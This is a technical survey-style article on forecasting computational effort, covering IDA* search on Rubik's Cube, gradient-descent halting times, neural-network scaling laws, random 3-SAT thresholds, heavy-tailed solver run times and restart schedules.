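Positions with the same heuristic value can require very different amounts of search. Among 1,000 positions with a value of 8, a search to depth 12 expanded between 2.4 million and 15.3 million nodes, while the conditional formula predicted 6.7 million for all of them. Zahavi and colleagues then searched the first six moves and applied the formula from there, which gave 2.7 million and 14.5 million for the two extremes. A similar calculation that searched the first four moves came within 1.3% for the value-6 position at depth 17. For the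 value-11 position it was 16% too high, slightly worse than the original formula.

### The objection to the proof

Korf, Reid and Edelkamp also offered a proof that their formula becomes exact in very deep searches. Dinh (2014), in _Serious Flaws in Korf et al.'s Analysis on Time Complexity of A*_, found a gap in the proof, which uses the distribution P at every level. From a single starting position, only levels far from the root have that distribution, so one can't simply add up all the levels.

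This criticism is correct, and the value-6 position shows how large the error can be at practical depths. But the cube's heuristic value never exceeds 11, so every node down to level d − 11 qualifies whatever the distribution, and only the last 11 levels can contribute an error. In a deep enough search, those levels are all far from the root, and the percentage error shrinks towards zero.

Dinh also disputed Korf and colleagues' general conclusion that a heuristic makes a search behave like a shallower one and does not slow its growth from level to level. Dinh argued that experiments with one heuristic per puzzle could not show this, and that an accurate heuristic often does slow the growth. This matters to people who design heuristics, but with fixed tables for the cube, the search has to expand every node down to level d − 11, so each extra move must eventually multiply the search's size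 by about 13.35. Neither objection changes the measured averages for random cubes.

### From search depth to solving time

To use the 2001 formula, a forecaster needs the exact rules, the branching factor, the distribution of heuristic values and the search depth. The branching factor follows from the rules, and the distribution comes from the tables or from a random sample, so neither requires solving a scrambled cube. The depth is harder to know in advance, because the formula predicts the effort of a complete search to a chosen depth but not the length of the solution. Korf's workstation took less than four hours to complete a search to depth 16 and about two days for depth 17. Korf expected depth 18 to take just under four weeks. A forecaster who expects a 16-move solution when the shortest has 18 moves will underestimate the effort by a factor of about 180.

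The rules do allow a reasonable guess at the solution depth. Level 18 is the first with more nodes than the cube has positions, which suggests that a typical cube needs about 18 moves. Of Korf's ten random cubes, one needed 16 moves, three needed 17 and six needed 18. The number of nodes searched still ranged from 3.7 billion to 1.02 trillion. Even among the 18-move cubes, the slowest took about four times as many nodes as the fastest, because the last search stops when it finds a solution, which can happen early or late.

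Korf also proposed a rough estimate of the search needed for a whole solution, which is the number of positions divided by the number of table entries. This gives 250 billion nodes, while the average for the ten cubes was 353 billion, 1.4 times as many. The estimate doesn't require the solution's length, but Korf introduced it alongside the ten results. He suggested that it works because two errors partly cancel.

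A forecast can also show that a search is not worth starting. _Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics_ (Holte) cites a 2001 estimate that solving one 24-puzzle, the five-by-five sliding-tile puzzle, would take 50,000 years of processor time with a simple heuristic. Korf later reduced this to 7,600 years to allow for faster computers. Like Rivest's estimate for factoring, these figures apply to only one method. _Predicting the size of IDA*'s search tree_ (Lelis, Zilles and Holte, 2013) reports that 24-puzzle searches to depth 110 took about 90 hours on average with a better heuristic.

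Breyer and Korf (2008), in _Recent Results from Analyzing the Performance of Heuristic Search_, adapted the formula to A*, a method that remembers positions to avoid expanding them again. Their predictions for the 15-puzzle with a simple heuristic were within 5%, but they relied on the number of distinct positions at each depth, which Korf and Schultze had found in 2005 by enumerating them. Lelis and colleagues described accurate prediction for A* as an open problem when the positions can't be enumerated. Breyer and Korf also found that their predictions for iterative deepening were about 76% too low when they wrongly assumed that the heuristic's two tables, which covered different tiles, were independent. The tables are not independent because two tiles can't occupy the same square.

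### Estimating a tree from random probes

Donald Knuth proposed a simpler way to estimate the size of a search tree in 1975. As Lelis and colleagues describe it, a program walks down from the root, chooses a child at random at each step, and assumes that the branches it skips look like the one it takes. If the nodes along the way have b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on children, the estimate is

1 + b₁ + b₁b₂ + b₁b₂b₃ + …

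For example, suppose the root has two children, one with no children and one with three, so the tree has six nodes. Half of all probes give 1 + 2 = 3, and the other half give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, so the average is 6. The average is correct for any finite tree, because a node that the program has a one in a thousand chance of reaching counts as a thousand nodes when the program reaches it. But single probes can be very inaccurate when the tree is unbalanced. If most of the nodes lie beyond 20 successive two-way choices, only about one probe in a million reaches them, and the rest give estimates that are far too low.

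A later method by Pang Chen sorts the nodes at each level into types and expands one random node of each type to represent the others. Lelis and colleagues improved it by using heuristic values to define the types. Their version predicted the size of their 90-hour searches in 37 seconds, with an average error of 10%. The conditional formula took more than an hour, and its average error was about twenty times the true size. The researchers suspect that small errors in the formula's probabilities build up from level to level. Chen's method avoids these errors because it samples the tree of the problem being solved.

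### Progress estimates in branch-and-bound solvers

Branch and bound is a standard method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver splits the problem in two, for example by requiring x ≤ 3 in one part and x ≥ 4 in the other, and calculates a limit on how good any solution in each part could be. It discards any part that cannot beat the best solution found so far. These parts also form a tree, but its size depends on when the solver finds good solutions, so it is harder to predict than the size of the cube's search tree.

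Researchers have adapted Knuth's probes to estimate the size of such trees during a run. The more common measure of progress is the gap between the best solution and the best remaining limit. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) notes that this gap often goes long periods without improving and then jumps, and discusses tree-size estimates as an alternative.

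*Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) describes a recent estimator for the solver SCIP. It reads the log of an unfinished run and, at each recorded moment, models the final tree size as

n + u × xᵍ

where n is the number of nodes already processed, u is the number still open, g is the remaining gap and x is a growth rate. With 1,000 processed nodes, 50 open ones and a gap of 10, the formula gives about 3,900 nodes if x is 1.5 and 52,200 if x is 2. Even a moderate error in the growth rate can therefore make the estimate useless. The estimator also needs part of a run, so it can't predict the time before the solver starts.

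Solvers also use models of the search tree to save work. In *Further Results on an Abstract Model for Branching* (2019), better rules for choosing which variable to split on made the solver SCIP 11% faster on problems with large trees. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an option that stops testing variables when a better choice seems unlikely. These uses only require comparing choices, which is easier than predicting a solving time.

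### Learned and inadmissible heuristics

A neural network trained to estimate distances may overestimate them, which makes it an inadmissible heuristic. The conditional formula can still make predictions, because it needs only sampled heuristic values. Lelis and colleagues tested the formula on the cube with a heuristic they had multiplied by 1.5, which made it inadmissible and inconsistent. With their best settings, the average error for individual starting positions was 2% to 3%. The same change gave errors of 32% to 39% on a puzzle where a stack of 15 pancakes is sorted by flipping part of it.

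These heuristics were still tables multiplied by a constant. Holte describes small neural networks that replace such tables, but doesn't predict search size for them. Thayer, Stern and Lelis studied searches that accept longer solutions, and found two ways to estimate the remaining work more accurately than earlier methods. Those estimates help during a search, but none of these studies matches the cube result with an advance prediction for a learned heuristic. Overestimates also make the search depth harder to predict, because the search can first succeed at a limit higher than the length of the shortest solution.

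## Gradient descent: step counts that become certain on large random problems

A search for the shortest solution to Rubik's Cube covers billions of positions, and the size of the search is predictable because the differences between positions average out. The same kind of averaging makes it possible to predict how many steps gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, will take, but only on some problems.

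Gradient descent adjusts a list of numbers, x, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the current numbers do their job. At each step it calculates the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and moves x a little way in the opposite direction:

new x = old x − α × gradient

Here α is the step size. The method usually approaches the minimum without reaching it, so a solving time is only meaningful for a stated accuracy. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so a common rule is to stop when the gradient's squared length falls below a threshold.

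### Condition numbers and convergence rates

Suppose the loss is a bowl with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A standard step size is one divided by the largest curvature, or 1/100. The first step then reaches the bottom in the steep direction, but each step removes only 1% of the remaining distance in the shallow one. The condition number, κ, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 100 here.

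A convergence rate states how fast the error shrinks as the steps add up. For gradient descent on a bowl, t steps multiply the squared gradient by at most

(1 − 1/κ)²ᵗ

With κ = 100, reducing the squared gradient by a factor of a million takes at most ln(1,000,000)/(−2 ln 0.99) steps, or about 690. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 115 more.

Polyak momentum, a method from 1964, adds part of the previous move to each new one and so builds up speed along a shallow slope. Leaving constants aside, its worst-case rate is

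[(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]²ᵗ

which is (9/11)²ᵗ for κ = 100 and gives about 35 steps. The omitted multiplier makes this a little too low, and from the worst starting point the method needs 46. With κ = 10,000, the two rates give about 69,000 steps and 345, because the first number grows in proportion to κ and the second in proportion to √κ.

A forecaster can calculate these bounds from κ alone. But gradient descent takes the full 690 steps only if the whole starting error lies in the shallowest direction, which is very unlikely on a problem with thousands of directions.

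### Why large random problems take the same number of steps

Paquette, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2020), in *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models*, calculated what happens from a typical starting point. They studied least squares, the problem of predicting n measured values from weighted sums of d features. If A is the table of data, with n rows and d columns, b is the list of measured values and x is the list of weights, the loss is

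‖Ax − b‖² / 2n

This is a bowl in d dimensions. Its curvatures along d perpendicular directions are the eigenvalues of the matrix AᵀA/n, and the full set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

The researchers let n and d grow together, with a fixed ratio r = d/n. The halting time is the number of steps until the squared gradient falls below a threshold. They proved that, as the problem grows, the probability that the halting time equals one particular whole number approaches 1. The proof excludes thresholds equal to one of the squared gradient's limiting values. The whole number is the same whether the entries of A follow a bell curve or come from coin tosses, as long as they are independent and have the same mean and variance.

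The first part of the explanation is that the squared gradient adds up contributions from d directions. After t steps, gradient descent has multiplied the gradient in a direction of curvature λ by (1 − λ/λmax)ᵗ, where λmax is the largest curvature. The starting error in each direction is random, but with thousands of directions the randomness averages out, much as the share of heads settles near one half in a long series of tosses. If the measured values contain no noise, the squared gradient after t steps approaches

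R² × the average of λ²(1 − λ/λmax)²ᵗ over the spectrum

where R² is the average squared distance between the starting weights and the true ones. Noise adds a similar term.

Second, the spectrum itself stops being random as the matrix grows. Marčenko and Pastur proved in 1967 that the eigenvalues of large random matrices of this kind settle into a fixed distribution. Apart from possible zeros, this distribution runs from σ²(1 − √r)² to σ²(1 + √r)², where σ² is the variance of the entries. It depends on how the entries are distributed only through σ².

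Random data with about two features for every three examples have a condition number of 100. If such data are noise-free, the formula gives 136 steps for the millionfold cut, a fifth of the worst-case number. Only a small share of the directions are nearly as shallow as the shallowest, so the error along the others shrinks much faster than the worst-case bound allows for.

When r is 1, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and the condition number grows without limit. The error then falls as a power of t instead of by a fixed percentage per step. The table compares the rates, without constants, for gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated method, another form of momentum.

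| Method | Noise in measured values | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | No | 1/t² | 1/t²·⁵ |
| Nesterov's method | No | 1/t³ | 1/t⁴ |
| Gradient descent | Yes | d/t² | 1/t¹·⁵ |
| Nesterov's method | Yes | d/t³ | (log t)/t³ |

Suppose the squared gradient has to fall to a millionth of R²λmax², the starting value of the noise-free worst-case bound for gradient descent. The worst-case bounds, including constants, are 999 steps for gradient descent and 199 for Nesterov's method, while the average-case formulas give about 117 and 30. With noise, the worst-case bounds grow with the number of features, so they become useless on very large problems. The average-case rates don't depend on the number of features.

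For other values of r, gradient descent has the same percentage decline per step in the average case as in the worst case, but an extra factor of 1/t¹·⁵ lowers the average further. This factor makes a large difference when r is close to 1 but little when κ is small.

### Assumptions and tests

The theorem requires that the errors in the starting weights are independent, average zero and have equal variance. The noise must meet similar conditions, and the data must not depend on either. As the problem grows, the spectrum must converge to a fixed, bounded distribution, and its largest eigenvalue must converge too. Methods that use the smallest eigenvalue, such as Polyak momentum, also need that one to converge. These conditions cover some data with correlated features, and networks in which the first layer keeps random weights and only the last layer is trained. But correlated data have a different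 spectrum, so their halting time is different.

In simulations, Paquette and colleagues drew the entries from a bell curve, a two-valued distribution and a distribution with heavier tails. For all three, the halting times converged to the same number, and their spread fell in proportion to 1/√d. At 32 features, the heavier-tailed data occasionally produced a very high condition number and a very long run, but these outliers disappeared on larger problems. In 8,000 runs with 4,096 features and r = 1, the spread in the squared gradient was too small to see on a graph. Halting times also became more consistent as problems grew for logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and for training on small random batches of data, although the theorem covers neither.

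A forecaster can calculate the number of steps in advance, without solving the problem. The inputs are r, the variance of the entries, the noise level, the typical starting error and the required accuracy. For real data, the forecaster also has to estimate the spectrum. Calculating every eigenvalue exactly would take more work than solving the least-squares problem directly, so the prediction is most useful when the spectrum is known from theory or can be estimated well enough with little computation.

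### The information exponent

The loss of a neural network is usually not bowl-shaped, and a random starting point may lie in a region that is almost flat. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) analysed the simplest networks with this difficulty. Each input is a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The correct output is f(z) plus noise, where f is a known function and z measures how far the input extends along a hidden direction that the learner has to find. At each step the learner calculates a gradient from one new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

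Progress depends on the overlap m between the learner's guess and the hidden direction, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are perpendicular. In d dimensions, a random guess has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for d = 3,000. Near m = 0 the average loss is approximately

constant − c × mᵏ

The power k is called the information exponent. It determines how steeply the loss slopes towards the solution, because the slope is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. Ignoring constant factors, at an overlap of 0.02 the slope is 50 times smaller for k = 2 than for k = 1, and 2,500 times smaller for k = 3.

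| Information exponent | Example of f(z) | Growth in steps | Steps for d = 3,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z or z³ | d | 3,000 |
| 2 | z² | d log d | 24,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 9 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 27 billion |

For k of 3 or more, the number of steps grows as dᵏ⁻¹, apart from logarithmic factors. Without noise, the number of steps needed to climb from the starting overlap would be about dᵏᐟ² divided by the step size. But gradients from single examples are noisy, and over so many steps the accumulated noise would exceed the small starting overlap. The step size therefore has to shrink to about d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ², which raises the total to dᵏ⁻¹.

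A small change to f can make the hidden direction much harder to detect. On average z³ rises with z, and the learner can use this trend to detect the direction. Subtracting 3z cancels the trend exactly, so the learner has to rely on a much weaker signal.

If k is at least 2, the learner spends almost all its steps escaping the flat region, much as an evolutionary algorithm spends most of its time at the gap on the bit-string problem Jump. After that it needs only about d more steps, whatever k is. Ben Arous and colleagues illustrated this in 3,000 dimensions, where runs that started at random followed visibly different paths through the flat region, while runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 stayed close to the path that theory predicts. Step counts for least squares don't vary this way because they average over thousands of directions, whereas here the time depends on the overlap with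 one.

Forecasting with the exponent requires knowing f, and in most practical problems nobody does. The function that the learner fits also matters. If the true function is z² − 1 and the learner fits a straight line, the average loss is flat, so the learner never finds the direction. The theorem assumes that the average loss keeps falling as the overlap rises from 0 to 1. The researchers point out that nobody can check this assumption from data, because it concerns the unknown distribution that produced the data.

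### Other methods need fewer steps

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the method, also needs roughly dᵏ⁻¹ steps when k is at least 2. A learner can sometimes avoid this limit by first transforming the outputs, for example by squaring them, because the transformed function may have a lower information exponent. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation can achieve. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for polynomials that are symmetric about zero, such as z², and 1 for all others. It is therefore 1 for z³ − 3z, and a method that Chen and Meka published in 2020 needs only about d examples where ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs about d².

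Apparently minor choices in training can have the same effect. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) describes earlier work showing that using every example twice lowers the exponent. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that the step size also helps determine which exponent applies. A forecaster therefore has to know the details of the training method as well as the target function to predict even the growth rate.

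### From abrupt learning to smooth curves

Large networks learn many things at once. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, extended the theory to targets with many hidden directions, each with its own strength a. If the information exponent is k and the closest neuron starts with an overlap m with a direction, the network learns that direction after a time proportional to

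1 / (a × mᵏ⁻²)

The network learns almost nothing about the direction until shortly before that time, and has learned it almost completely shortly afterwards. With k = 4, doubling the initial overlap makes learning four times as fast. The formula is precise, but using it requires knowing the strength of a direction that hasn't been found yet and the initial overlap, which depends on chance.

The total loss is much easier to extrapolate. If the strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the hundredth direction takes about a hundred times as long as the first, apart from logarithmic factors and chance. Each direction contributes the square of its strength to the loss until it is learned, so the loss falls roughly as 1/t. The many sudden drops add up to a smooth curve, called a power law, which somebody could extend accurately without knowing what the network will learn next.

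Some theories also predict levels of loss for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports on eight-layer transformers trained on artificial sentences. As the training set grew, the test loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the levels the theory had predicted. The prediction requires knowing the rules that generated the sentences, and nobody has such rules for ordinary text.

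### Predicting the loss of language models

For real text, researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to small training runs and extend them to larger ones. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. For a model with P parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on D tokens, it has the form

loss = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the lowest loss that any model of the family could reach, and the fit supplies all five constants.

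*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) returns to the bowl to improve on this. It treats training as noisy gradient descent on a bowl with infinitely many directions, whose curvatures fall as a power law. A model with P parameters can move only along the P steepest directions. Its loss is the sum of four parts: an unavoidable minimum, the error in the directions it lacks, the error that training hasn't yet removed in the others, and the noise from using small batches of data. The resulting formula gives the loss from the number of parameters, the batch size and the number of steps, using up to eight fitted constants.

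The two researchers fitted both formulas to small runs and tested them on models of up to two billion parameters, trained with up to a thousand times as much computing power. By their measure, the bowl formula's error was 2.5 and the Chinchilla law's was 9.0. The Chinchilla law had fitted the small runs better, with an error of 0.8 against 2.8, so a close fit to known results was a poor guide to predictive accuracy. When the larger runs used only about twenty times as much computing power as the small ones, the two formulas predicted about equally well. The bowl formula still overstates the effect of changing the initial step size.

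Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* that whole loss curves have a common shape. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, each for the length of training that makes the best use of computing power at its size. From each loss curve they subtracted its estimated minimum, E, and then divided the result by its final value. When the step size shrank towards zero, the rescaled curves of different models differed less for much of training than repeated runs of a single model normally do.

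When the step size is constant, a power law explains the curves' common shape. Suppose the loss above E is 1/√t + 1/√P in suitable units, and training time grows in proportion to P. Every model's loss above E is then 1.5 times its final value a quarter of the way through training, so a model that is 0.6 above E at that point should finish 0.4 above it. For other step-size schedules, Qiu and colleagues corrected a constant-step curve for gradient noise, again with a formula derived for a bowl-shaped loss. With one fitted constant, the corrected curve matched the curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. However, the theory assumes the power law and does not derive its exponents.

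Even an accurate forecast of loss can give a poor forecast of the number of steps. Suppose E is 1.80, the loss above E falls as t⁻⁰·³, and a formula predicts a loss of 2.00 after a certain number of steps. If the true loss at that point is 2.02, the formula is off by only 1%, but the model needs 37% more steps than predicted to reach 2.00 because the curve is nearly flat there.

### Loss and success at tasks

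A language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. Developers can use an accurate loss forecast to decide how long to train a model, but the forecast doesn't show when the trained model will solve a given problem. One reason is that a skill needed for the problem may contribute very little to the average, as a single weak direction does in Ren and colleagues' theory. Another is that solving a problem after training is a separate search, whose steps are tokens, actions or repeated attempts, and the number of training steps doesn't directly indicate how many of these the model will need.

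Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, compared forecasts of loss with forecasts of other measures on 682 real training runs. Forecasters saw the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest. A score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it was perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, the best scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method reliably identified runs that were going to fail.

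Knowing what will change during a run can greatly improve predictions of its final loss. In one test, some runs included a code change that took effect only after the observed first 20% of the run. Two language models read descriptions of the runs and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. One predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

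Zhao and colleagues also tried to forecast the progress of AI agents doing research, measured by the best result an agent had found so far. This measure stays flat for long periods and then jumps. When given only the first 5% to 20% of a single run, no forecaster did better than repeating the last value. Forecasts based on several runs of the same task did do better, and the predicted ranking of tasks by remaining improvement had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking.

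## Random logic puzzles: when solving times vary enormously

Gradient descent takes almost the same number of steps on all large random least-squares problems because the problems are so alike. Random logic puzzles also become more alike in some respects as they grow, and theory can predict with near certainty whether most large ones have a solution. But solving times can still vary greatly between puzzles of the same size, and between runs of the same solver on one puzzle.

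In a satisfiability problem, or SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause needs at least one of its conditions to hold. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, gives an example with ten variables and three clauses:

- x₃ is true, or x₇ is false, or x₈ is false.
- x₁ is false, or x₂ is false, or x₇ is true.
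- x₃ is false, or x₇ is false, or x₉ is false.

Making x₃ true and x₂ and x₉ false satisfies all three clauses, whatever values the other seven variables have.

In random 3-SAT, a computer generates each clause by picking three variables at random and tossing a coin for each to decide whether true or false satisfies the clause. Each clause rules out one of the eight combinations of its variables' values, so with n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ.

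### A threshold near 4.27 clauses per variable

Almost all large random 3-SAT formulas have a solution if they have fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost none do if they have more. Yet with 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average number of solutions is still about 220,000, and it falls below one only at 5.19 clauses per variable. Between these two ratios, most formulas have no solution, but a few have so many that the average stays above one.

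Physicists calculated the threshold with the cavity method, a technique from the study of disordered magnets. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina extended the calculation to longer clauses in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*. These calculations are not proofs, but Ding, Sly and Sun (2014) proved in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* that the threshold exists and has the predicted value when k, the number of variables per clause, is large enough. For shorter clauses, mathematicians knew that the change from solvable to unsolvable was sharp, but couldn't rule out that its location kept shifting as n grew. In 2026 Gaia Carenini, and shortly afterwards an internal OpenAI model, proved that the location converges to a fixed value for every k from 3 upwards.

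*The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) explains the OpenAI proof. The proof adds random clauses one at a time until the formula has no solution. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution, and a new clause destroys the last solutions only if all its variables are frozen at the wrong values. If 200 of 1,000 variables are frozen, each variable in a random clause has a 0.1 chance of being frozen at the wrong value, so a three-variable clause has about a one in a thousand chance of destroying the last solutions. The proof shows that few variables are frozen on average as the clauses accumulate, so the number of clauses at which solutions disappear varies little compared with the number of variables.

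The proof doesn't give the threshold's value. For 3-SAT, the cavity method gives 4.26675. In *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, Lundow (2017) used simulations and an unproved assumption to argue that the threshold is at most 4.262. With 10,000 variables, these two values differ by fewer than 50 clauses.

Solving time peaks near the same ratio. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, tested a backtracking solver, which sets one variable at a time, works out the consequences, and undoes its latest choice when it meets a contradiction. With few clauses, the solver found solutions quickly because many existed. With many clauses, contradictions appeared early, so it could soon prove that no solution existed. Near the threshold, solutions were rare and contradictions appeared only after many choices. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability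 Proofs for Random k-CNF* reports the same pattern in later experiments, with very low effort below the threshold, a steep rise at it, and a rapid decline above it.

A forecaster can calculate the ratio immediately, but it predicts only typical difficulty. Gent and Walsh (1994) found regions away from the peak where puzzles were usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard.

### Clusters of solutions

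*The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) argues that the threshold itself can't be the general explanation for why puzzles are hard, despite the peak, because puzzles with long clauses become hard at far fewer clauses per variable. With k variables in each clause, solutions exist up to about 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per variable, but the best algorithm with a proven guarantee works only up to about 2ᵏ (ln k)/k. For k = 50, the first limit is almost nine times the second.

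The arrangement of the solutions changes near the lower number. Below it, most solutions form one connected region, where a searcher can move between them by changing a few variables at a time. Above it, almost all solutions lie in separate clusters, and moving between clusters requires changing a fixed share of the variables at once. Mathematicians have proved that such clusters exist when k is 8 or more, over a range of ratios below the threshold.

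Clustering makes it plausible that local search will have trouble finding solutions, but doesn't prove it. The proof that solutions cluster leaves out a tiny fraction of them, and an algorithm might find the ones it leaves out. In the symmetric binary perceptron, a related puzzle, the solutions are clustered at every ratio of constraints to variables, yet algorithms still solve it at low ratios.

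A stronger condition, the overlap gap property, does lead to a proof. It holds if any two solutions are either close together or far apart, with no pair in between. Suppose a puzzle has 1,000 variables, and its solutions always differ in at most 100 variables or at least 300. Suppose this is also true of solutions to different versions of the puzzle, which someone makes by replacing one clause at a time until the whole formula is new. The argument then runs as follows:

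1. The first and last formulas are unrelated, and one can usually show that their solutions are far apart, so an algorithm's answers to them differ in at least 300 variables.
2. As the formula changes, the distance from the first answer rises from 0 to at least 300, but it can never lie between 100 and 300.
3. At some point the distance therefore jumps across the gap, so replacing a single clause changes at least 200 variables in the answer.
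4. A stable algorithm, whose answer changes only slightly when the formula does, can't make that jump. It must fail on at least one of the formulas.

Many algorithms that work well on random problems are stable, including those that set each variable by looking only at nearby clauses and those that calculate their answers with low-degree polynomials. For long clauses, the simple gap in distances between pairs of solutions appears only in the upper half of the range where solutions exist. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021) therefore uses forbidden patterns of distances among many solutions. It proves that low-degree polynomials succeed up to about 2ᵏ (ln k)/k clauses per variable and fail above about 4.9 times that ratio. For clauses of 50 variables, the proof of failure covers roughly the upper half of the range in which solutions exist but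 no known algorithm is guaranteed to find them.

The claim that every fast algorithm fails there is only a conjecture, which Gamarnik considers reasonable but out of reach of current methods. An overlap gap is also not a certain sign of difficulty, since *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) cites easy problems that have one.

A competing conjecture attributes the difficulty to frozen variables, here meaning variables that keep one value throughout a cluster. In simulations with short clauses, an algorithm based on this idea performed very well. Gamarnik objects that with long clauses, all known algorithms fail at ratios well below the limit that the conjecture implies.

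None of these theorems explains the peak for 3-SAT, because they apply only to longer clauses. In practice, a method called Survey Propagation often finds solutions to 3-SAT formulas quite close to the threshold. The theorems also don't give a number of steps, so a forecaster can use them to predict that a kind of algorithm will fail on large puzzles, but not how long another kind will take.

### One backtrack or more than 100,000

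A solver's own random choices can affect solving time as much as the puzzle does. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) made backtracking solvers choose at random whenever several variables looked equally good to set next. They then ran a solver 10,000 times on a single puzzle. The puzzle was an 11-by-11 grid, already about 30% filled in, to be completed with no symbol repeated in any row or column.

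Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had not finished after a million. Blind search varies far less. If its median run took one test, only about one run in a million would take more than 20.

Gomes and colleagues described these times with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a run longer than x falls as a power of x:

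P(time > x) ≈ C/xᵅ, with α between 0 and 2

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. A line through the two figures for the grid gives an α of about 0.4. With that value, the average of N runs typically grows as N¹·⁵, so ten times as many runs give an average about 30 times as high. The average in the experiment also kept jumping as more runs were added, while the median soon settled at 1.

The mean solving time is infinite only in the model. The solver never searches the same part of the space twice, so every run must eventually end and the true mean is finite. But that mean may depend on runs so long and rare that no practical experiment includes them.

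These results also changed the explanation of puzzles that seem exceptionally hard. When Gomes and colleagues added a little randomness to the solver, some runs solved such puzzles quickly. The difficulty therefore came partly from pairing the puzzle with one fixed order of choices.

### Backdoors

In *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity*, Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) proposed backdoors as a reason for such variation. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once set correctly, lets the solver's fast rules finish the puzzle without any more guessing. If a puzzle has 1,000 variables and a known backdoor of ten, the solver has to try at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

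A solver that happens to set the backdoor variables early finishes almost immediately. One that first sets some other variable wrongly may search a huge region with no solutions before it goes back to change it. A small backdoor can therefore produce both very short and very long runs.

Backdoors also help explain why a problem's size predicts so little about its solving time. Williams and colleagues noted that solvers could handle some planning and hardware-checking problems with up to a million variables, far more than worst-case theory would suggest. They found small backdoors in real-world problems, but random 3-SAT formulas don't seem to have them. Near the threshold, solvers at that time could fail on random formulas with only a few hundred variables.

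A forecaster who knew the size of the smallest backdoor could calculate a useful limit on solving time, but finding that backdoor is a hard search. There are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten variables from 1,000, and each choice has 1,024 settings to test. Without hints about where to look, even finding a three-variable backdoor would require up to 1.3 billion tests.

### How restarts repair the mean

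Suppose a solver takes 10 seconds on 90% of its runs and a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, on the other 10%. The average is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,009 seconds

or about 28 hours. If the user instead stops every run after 10 seconds and starts again with new random choices, each attempt has a 90% chance of success. The average number of attempts is 1/0.9, so the average time is 11.1 seconds. Only one search in 100,000 needs more than five attempts.

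By the same calculation, the 0.5% of grid-puzzle runs that last longer than 100,000 backtracks add at least 500 backtracks to the average. Restarting after every backtrack would solve the puzzle in only about two attempts. For the timetable, the longest 5% of runs add at least 50,000 backtracks to the average, and restarting after every 1,000 backtracks would reduce the average to at most 1,250. Gomes and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a hundredfold on planning, scheduling and circuit-design problems.

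Choosing the best cut-off requires knowing the run-time distribution. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a schedule that does well without this knowledge. Its runs have lengths of

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

in any chosen unit of time. Each time the schedule has completed a block, it repeats the block and then adds a run twice as long as the longest so far. If the best possible schedule takes an average time of ℓ, this one takes at most a constant multiple of ℓ log ℓ. No schedule that ignores the distribution can improve on the logarithm in general, but it is usually tiny compared with the extra factor in Levin's universal search.

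In the two-outcome example, with a unit of one second, the first run long enough to succeed is the first 16-second run, which begins after 64 seconds. So 90% of searches end at 74 seconds. The average is about 82 seconds, seven times as long as with the best cut-off but about 1,200 times as fast as never restarting.

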